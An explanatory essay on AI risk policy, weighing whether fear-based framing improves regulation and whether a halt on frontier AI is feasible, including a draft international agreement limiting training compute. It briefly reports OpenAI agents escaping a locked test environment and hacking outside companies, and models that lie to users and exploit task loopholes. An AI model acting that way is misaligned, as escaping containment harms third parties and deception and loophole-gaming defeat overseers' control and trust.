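# Fear in AI Risk Policy and Whether a Widely Available Technology Can Be Halted

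## Two questions and the nuclear comparison that joins them

Fear-based framing is the practice of presenting a risk mainly through its worst outcome, such as human extinction, in order to prompt action. The term applies whether or not the fear is justified. Since 2023, people concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over whether such framing leads governments to make better or worse policy. A second argument is about whether anyone could prevent the development of more capable AI at all. AI is at least partly a diffuse technology, meaning that many independent actors can develop or copy it and no single owner can withhold it. Both arguments involve comparisons with nuclear weapons, which is one reason people tend to treat the two arguments as one.

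In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and classed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. The statement proposed no measures. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

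Three years later, employees of the same companies asked for something more definite. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. The signatories reasoned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the day of publication, 28 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. A week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had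 disclosed that its own AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Even so, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

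The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, used the nuclear comparison to make one point about danger and another about control. He called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the bomb. He also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and asked for the same effort on AI. The second point does not follow from the first, because a technology can be as deadly as a nuclear weapon and much harder to track.

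International control of nuclear weapons rests largely on a treaty and an inspectorate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire one, and they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of the atom. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, describe how its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to make sure that nobody moves nuclear material into a military programme. Such verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, works because a bomb requires special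 materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that are detectable even in minute traces. Views of the regime's record are sharply opposed. Afina and Lewis call the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, whereas the Washington Free Beacon, in the subtitle of *The Perils of Pausing AI*, says that a treaty "didn't stop the spread of nukes" and will not rein in AI either.

### Two separate questions

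The first question is whether fear-based framing makes AI policy better or worse. This is separate from whether AI is dangerous, because a true warning can still rush a legislature into a bad law, and an exaggerated one might win funding for a useful inspection office. The second question is whether it is feasible to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, for a set time or until some condition holds. Evidence about how publics and officials behave when frightened helps answer the first question, while the second requires evidence about chips, costs and the rivalry between states. Answering one question does not settle the other, and some people hold, or nearly hold, each combination of answers.

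David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks the alarm justified and a halt feasible. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, wrote that the fate of humanity may depend on an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, and that governments could enforce one by controlling chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed both the 2023 statement and the 2026 letter, so he can hardly count as complacent. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. (His company had itself called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios reported. A mechanism for pausing is not a pause, but the two positions sit a little awkwardly together.)

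The reverse combination goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" drew attention away from worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. But they also denied that the AI race was "a preordained path", and wanted regulation to change its course. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise treats talk of human-level AI as a story that serves the companies, and rejects the idea that their present trajectory is inevitable. Neither group asks for a halt. They make the weaker claim that corporate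 choices drive AI development and that law can change those choices. Someone who believes this could still favour a halt on other grounds, such as labour or energy, while thinking extinction talk does only harm.

Afina and Lewis argue that fears of catastrophe are hypothetical and distract from documented harms, and that AI is difficult, if not impossible, to contain because software is intangible. David Moschella also doubts the alarm. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, he calls the nuclear analogy misleading because AI is not primarily a military technology. He thinks climate change is a closer match because AI, like fossil fuels, is widely used and brings large benefits, and its harms typically build up over time.

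### From prevention to adaptation

On the question of feasibility, a five-step scale places most of the views above more precisely than the choice people often pose between preventing a technology and governing it. At one end is prevention, where nobody ever builds the technology. Krueger's indefinite moratorium belongs there, at least for as long as it lasts. Next is delay, where somebody builds it, but later. Delay includes both a halt with an end date and a slowdown, or pacing. Pacing means deliberately reducing the speed of frontier development without stopping it, which Amodei (2026) asked for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

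The middle step is nonproliferation, which here means keeping a capability that already exists, or soon will, from spreading to more actors. The next step is to regulate use, so that many may have the technology but under rules. Afina and Lewis suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. The last step is adaptation, in which society assumes that others will have the technology and prepares for it. The aim is resilience, the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whoever holds the technology. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for more attention to adaptation, because controlling what gets developed and how it spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and also impedes beneficial uses.

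The scale shows that some disagreements are narrower than they sound. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered Amodei's November essay within a day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei take opposite sides on whether to "prevent" or "govern", but on the scale both are asking for delay. They differ over how much is needed and whether it can begin with a full stop.

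The steps can also be combined, and they require different things. A single capable defector can defeat prevention. Delay helps little unless somebody uses the extra time. Adaptation does not require rivals to agree, but it requires hospitals, utilities and software makers to do a lot of unglamorous work.

### What there is to control

How far up the scale a government can reach depends on how AI is made. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, computers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Each arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the training run. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and it comes mostly from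 specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of these chips in one cluster, while running a finished model for one user takes far fewer.

Some developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own machines and let customers send requests, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Others release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Once a model is released this way, the developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

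A chokepoint is an input that is hard to replace and made by few suppliers, so that controlling it controls the product. Enriched uranium is the standard nuclear example. For AI the obvious candidate is the advanced chip. Krueger and his co-authors want manufacturers to stop producing chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reply in effect that AI has no such chokepoint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they write that the core techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. Both sides may be partly right, because they have different things in mind. It takes large numbers of chips to train the next frontier model but not to run last year's open-weight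 model.

AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the clearest account of this difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few actors can afford to be at the frontier. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, and the cost of reaching it falls quickly after someone first does so. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first model able to help a novice hack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and that better methods and cheaper chips halve the cost every six months. After four years the same ability costs about $390,000, and after six years about $24,000. A government could monitor everyone able to pay at first, but after six years it would have to monitor small firms and hobbyists as well.

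Toner uses a thought experiment to contrast AI with nuclear weapons. If a bomb needed less uranium each year, inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Bomb-making has not developed this way, but she thinks AI does. The same policy can therefore be sensible or useless depending on its target. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, though they might well reduce the number of players able to build a world-class cluster. Toner recommends preparing for misuse of a fixed capability by strengthening defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She does not extend the argument to the danger that humans lose control of AI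 systems, where she is much less confident that adaptation would help.

If governments freeze the frontier at some level, the next level up becomes a fixed capability. The cost of reaching it falls every year as long as methods and chips keep improving, so the halt becomes harder to maintain. An indefinite halt would therefore have to restrain research or hardware as well as large training runs, and a temporary one would have to end before the cost had fallen too far.

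### Four tests of a policy

Judging whether fear makes policy better or worse requires a standard of good policy that does not depend on whether fear motivated the people who adopted it. A workable standard is that a good policy fits the evidence and its uncertainty, addresses the source of the harm, can be corrected if it proves mistaken, and achieves its aim.

Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example of why that matters. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime. The same fear motivated both versions, but the second targeted people much closer to the source of the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a measure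 restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. The first two conditions correspond roughly to the tests of evidence and source. The third relates to correction, because a legislature that never debated a rule has had less chance to find its faults.

The tests also apply to inaction. ITIF's Moschella draws from Covid-19 the lesson that governments should be patient, because major decisions made quickly and under great pressure go wrong. But patience is also a policy, and it is most vulnerable on the test of correction, because nobody can recall published weights or reverse an extinction, whereas legislators can repeal a licensing rule. The last test is the easiest to fudge, because a policy's supporters may have several aims and name only one. Toner suspects that some advocates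 of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because worries about AI takeover sound "wacky", and so end up defending a long-term regime against misuse when they want a short delay at the frontier.

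## The argument that alarm produces bad policy

People who think that alarm damages AI policy disagree about how. Some blame how frightened people judge odds, and others blame legislative haste, commercial self-interest or the limits of public attention. Each explanation could be right or wrong independently of the others, so each needs its own account of how a frightening message leads to a bad law.

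### Vivid outcomes and neglected odds

The best-researched explanation comes from psychology. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when an outcome arouses intense emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and not to how likely it is. His main evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing the cash rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

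Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water, and described the cancer to some of them in gruesome detail. When the risk was ten times higher, the mean offer was 173% higher with the plain description and 81% higher with the gruesome one. He had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant.

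When voters respond to the image of a disaster rather than its probability, they demand action against unlikely dangers, and elected officials take it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that governments, because they respond to public pressure, neglect probability in much the same way as individuals do.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, had already described how such a fear spreads. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, a striking event gets people talking, the talk makes examples easier to recall, the danger then seems more likely, and people talk about it more. Some people join in because they know little and take their cue from others, and some go along despite private doubts to avoid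 disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call the people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". A public caught up in a cascade can also suffer from probability neglect, which makes people give less weight to how likely the danger is.

The columnist Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, describes something close to a cascade in AI. He complains that leaders in the field amplify every piece of evidence that seems to confirm their thesis, which understandably frightens people too busy to follow the pattern. He writes that the fallout was exceptionally limited when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the theory of cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

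Kuran and Sunstein themselves were more even-handed. Their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights as well as McCarthyism, and their "availability entrepreneurs" include corporations that publicise huge damages awards to win changes in liability law. They wrote that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. The safeguards they proposed, such as peer review and better insulation of civil servants from mass pressure, would not necessarily lead to more regulation or less. A belief that spread through a cascade may therefore still be true.

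Probability neglect has a similar limit. In proportion, someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock should pay nearly $700 to avoid a 99% chance, and someone who would pay $10 to avoid the 99% chance should pay about ten cents to avoid the 1% chance. The experiment does not show which of the two offers was the mistake. People who neglect probability will overreact to a remote danger and underreact to a likely one, so calling their response an overreaction assumes that the danger is remote. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) make that assumption explicit in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, where they write that most high-consequence events "have tiny probabilities".

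Whether that is true of AI is in dispute. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He concedes that this is a best guess, not a measurement. But a much lower probability would still matter. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths. Calling extinction unlikely is therefore not enough to dismiss the risk, though this does not justify every precaution, since a precaution has to lower the risk and has drawbacks of its own.

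It may be impossible to put a number on the risk. In a footnote to his 2002 essay, Sunstein allowed that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. Tokson recommends this for AI, using the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But Sunstein (2024) warns in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that the rule has serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. This gives critics of alarm a better argument than calling people irrational. They can point out that a halt might also have a terrible worst case, such as leaving an authoritarian state in the lead.

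### Haste and sweeping rules

Fear may also affect the kind of rules that legislators write. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that includes the 1960s and 1970s predictions of famine and overpopulation. He thinks the dozens of norms for "responsible AI" are unnecessary at best. If governments turn them into law, he expects them to stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

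Lewis's list of failed panics is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. By Lewis's own figures, Covid-19 then killed 7 million people in three years, so a government that believed the exaggerated forecast would probably have prepared better than one that dismissed it. Such a list also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Lewis's best example of harmful fear is about unemployment rather than extinction.

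Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, writes in The Fulcrum's *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy* that a society acting out of fear "defaults to prohibition". He points to state bans on AI therapy tools and limits on AI companions. He worries that these will deny children tools that could improve their health, and would rather clarify existing law and rely on competitive markets. His examples show how a ban can do harm that nobody considered. But he traces the bills to unease left over from social media, not to warnings of extinction, and a ban on one use in one field is narrow.

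In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) objects to sweeping AI laws as such, arguing that people who want one comprehensive law misunderstand what they are regulating. AI, he says, is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine, and existing laws can cover those uses with some modification. He finds support in two people who seldom agree, President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan did write that AI is not exempt from existing laws, but she also wrote that new efforts must go ahead alongside enforcement, so she agrees with Lind only in part.

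Lind's approach suits harms that come from people using AI. It is less suited to cases where a developer loses control of a model during testing, before selling it for any purpose. Courts can punish the company afterwards, which is enough for a burglary but not for irreversible harm.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that fear leads to no rule at all. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction scenarios "a vessel for fear" and says they do not show the way to realistic policy change. He has long expected an AI catastrophe himself, but from a failure of alignment, in which a system does something other than what people intended, rather than from a malignant machine.

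The usual reply to concerns about hasty laws is that early warnings give legislators more time. Anthropic used this argument in 2025 to endorse Senate Bill 53, a California law on AI safety, writing that governance would come either "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". If legislators are most frightened in the week after a disaster, warnings beforehand could lead to calmer laws. That depends on legislators using the time and on the warnings not causing panic themselves.

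### Rules that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The argument that alarm leads to capture starts from the cost of compliance, much of which is the same for small and large companies. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that hurts its smaller competitors much more than itself, and warning of catastrophe would be a good way to get one.

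In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks also held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

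Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a broader version of the argument. In his letter to readers *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and to big AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free open-source rivals. He argues that overblown fears lead to regulation that leaves everyone worse off, as he believes happened with nuclear power. He supports a White House proposal for federal rules to override state laws that limit AI development, because a single state could otherwise stifle development across the country. He would still limit applications that harm people.

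Ng also cites a large British study of such messages and reports that the extinction message largely failed, while warnings about war and the environment did better. If so, his argument applies less to talk of extinction than to campaigns about harms he agrees are serious. Testing also measures whether a message persuades people, not whether it is true, and public health agencies test their slogans too.

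California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, is a useful check on the charge of regulatory capture. A committee limited the definition of a "large developer" to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the threshold had risen to $500 million for large frontier developers, and legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

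So this law does not fit the simple version of the charge, in which big companies use safety rules to crush small ones. A law can still give a subtler advantage to a company that already does what it requires, over equally large rivals that do not, and a revenue threshold does not prevent that. Rules on open-weight models could also hurt small companies, whatever their revenue, if they build on a model that its developer can no longer release. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* raises this worry, accusing Amodei of wanting to put open-source models in "software jail" while his company sought a stock market valuation near $1 trillion.

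These objections concern motives and effects, and neither bears on whether the warning is true. A company that profits from fire regulations may still be right that a building is a fire trap. Its motive is a reason to give its word less weight and to look for evidence from people who don't stand to profit. The same caution applies to investors in AI start-ups, who gain from having fewer rules. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Silicon Valley's libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down and leading to capture. He has a point, because an accusation that fits every rule doesn't help identify the bad ones.

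### Extinction and present harms

The most common complaint on the left is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. The first section described an early version from Gebru and her colleagues. Lennard (2026) made the complaint again in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, after several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. She argues that, whether or not the executives believe what they say, existential risk is a "highly convenient" subject for companies that would prefer not to discuss data centres or AI in warfare. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI.

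A focus on extinction produces bad policy in this way only if attention is scarce, so that an hour spent on extinction is an hour taken from pollution or surveillance. That is plausible for a legislative committee with a crowded calendar but less obviously true of the public, and experiments would be needed to show whether one worry displaces another. Lennard's own examples fit her argument poorly, since opposition to data centres grew during years when warnings of extinction were common. Fortune reported that one of the libertarians arguing with Amodei in August blamed him for feeding the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. If that critic is right, warnings of extinction have helped Lennard's cause.

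The critics also want different things. Sacks and Ng want fewer limits on development. Frazier treats state bills to protect children from chatbots as products of fear, whereas Lennard counts classroom bans on AI as part of a healthy reaction to real harm. Butterick wants courts to hold the companies to account. A legislator who accepted that fear produces bad policy would still not know whether to repeal a law or write a stricter one. The critics agree only that extinction is the wrong place to start, and that view has to rest on a judgement about the risk itself.

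### When reassurance misleads

Too little fear can also distort policy. Early in 2020 Sunstein applied the idea of probability neglect to the coronavirus in a column for Bloomberg Opinion. He wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but that many people were more scared than they had reason to be. He advised officials to tell them how low their risk was. A writer at UnHerd asked how anyone could call a fear exaggerated without knowing the size of the threat. On 26 March Sunstein published another column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*.

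In fairness, Sunstein had written "as of now", and the risk to most individuals that week may well have been low. But a government has to consider the total harm across the population. Sunstein himself wrote in 2002 that one person may sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but that the same risk deserves a good deal of attention when 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them will be harmed. He also described how people treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero. In one study, when researchers told people the tiny chance of dying on a single car journey, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. An accurate and reassuring figure can thus lead people to drop an easy precaution.

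Sunstein, the leading theorist of overreaction, still recommends fear-based framing when the danger is real. In his 2002 essay, he advises a government that wants to raise concern about such a danger to draw attention to the worst case rather than to statistics.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) argues that the reassuring experts have lost their credibility. For a decade, he writes, they dismissed AI as hype and expected progress to stall, while a small group with seemingly insane views kept being right. Sharp lists mistaken alarms, including the belief at OpenAI in 2019 that GPT-2, a weak text generator by later standards, was too dangerous to release. Both lists can be accurate, because Bregman's is mostly about what AI would be able to do and Sharp's about the damage it would cause. Someone with an excellent record of predicting capabilities may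 have a poor record of predicting damage, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

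## The argument for warning plainly and halting development

People who want a halt think the alarm is proportionate to the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and his co-authors work, like Yudkowsky and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they share much of the book's pessimism. But their case for a halt assumes only that the chance of extinction is around 10%.

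### What a 10% risk would justify

Many experts give similar estimates. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, a large minority, 38%, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues also cite Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation.

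Advocates of a halt point out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Aviation allows a more exact comparison. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, an airliner flying nonstop for a year would face a risk of about one in 114,000. A 10% risk from AI is more than 11,000 times as large, and it applies to everyone alive.

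The two numbers have very different origins, however. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which also supports having a way to pause AI, notes that aviation has historical data and known ways of failing, whereas advanced AI systems are new, opaque and changing fast. Still, an aviation regulator that had only guesses about a new aircraft would keep it on the ground, so the lack of data does not obviously favour continuing development.

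A more serious difficulty is that a safety standard sets how much risk is tolerable but not how to reduce it. Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Engineers cannot read a model's goals from its parameters or correct them by hand. Present models still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give way to clever prompts, despite their developers' best efforts. If companies cannot fix these problems in weak systems, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect success with systems so powerful that a failure would leave no chance to try again.

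The case for speaking plainly follows from the same premise. The MIRI authors believe that world leaders would find the will for a halt if they understood the danger, although they offer no evidence for this beyond the size of the stakes. As they note, someone might also favour a halt out of worry about unemployment or war. But unemployment would not explain why a halt must cover every country, or why it might last for decades. A campaign that left out extinction would ask for drastic measures while hiding the reason for them. It might also lead to the wrong measures, as in Toner's example of advocates who talk about terrorists.

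### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement whose members would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close a given system is to that point, so in practice the agreement restricts things that inspectors can count or look at, such as chips and the size of training runs.

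The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under them would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. Both countries have to take part, because if only the more cautious one halted, the other would take the lead. The paper estimates that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the US and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It predicts that the two powers would bring in nearly every other state through influence, access to chips and, where necessary, sanctions.

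Under the proposal, no one could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Some developers were already using more than that in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. Existing models could keep running, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. But no one could use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on large datasets, because otherwise developers could make an old model much more capable.

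The proposal would ideally limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It instead limits FLOP, the number of computing operations used in training, which inspectors can measure. Because of the same uncertainty, the proposal sets the limit low and calls for the halt to begin before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would have to police inference (the running of finished models) as well as stop further training.

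A ceiling on training would achieve little if developers could train in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would therefore have to be in a declared site open to inspectors within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At half their maximum speed, using low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor how the declared chips were used as well as count them.

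Inspectors could check that a cluster was not training new models by using resident staff, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, or the cluster's chips could be connected with slow cables. Chips have to exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a cluster with slow connections can run old models but cannot train new ones efficiently. If inspectors still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

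Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to find. The authors think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is far below the size they expect governments to detect reliably.

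The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but reluctantly includes them because AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. On the estimate it uses, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 8.1 × 10^25 at the start, and the 16 unsupervised chips would do the work of about 1,300. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

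Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose proposed "Compute Pause Button" also works through chips, would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, which would eventually mean monitoring home computers. The MIRI authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead stop research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered small clusters, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

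Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of anyone working towards superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it resumed dangerous work. These terms are much harsher than those of the NPT. That treaty has survived even though several states outside it have acquired nuclear weapons, but this proposal is based on the view that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

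The halt would have no end date. Members might lift it once researchers had built a years-long record of solving alignment problems and reached a consensus on methods, which could take decades.

The authors acknowledge the plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its technological lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspections might expose sensitive information. Leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between living with the risk and abandoning the agreement to race against that project. The authors also admit that no government currently has the will to adopt the plan, and they sketch a gradual approach that would start with transparency between the US and China.

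One of their assumptions now looks weak. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously able to do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. But in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. An agreement signed now would probably need the intrusive checks on inference that they had hoped to avoid.

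### Slowing down without a ceiling

Several proposals from 2026 keep inspections but drop the fixed limit on training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes whole-lab inspection, in which the US and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. According to the article, access would be simple to arrange because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments.

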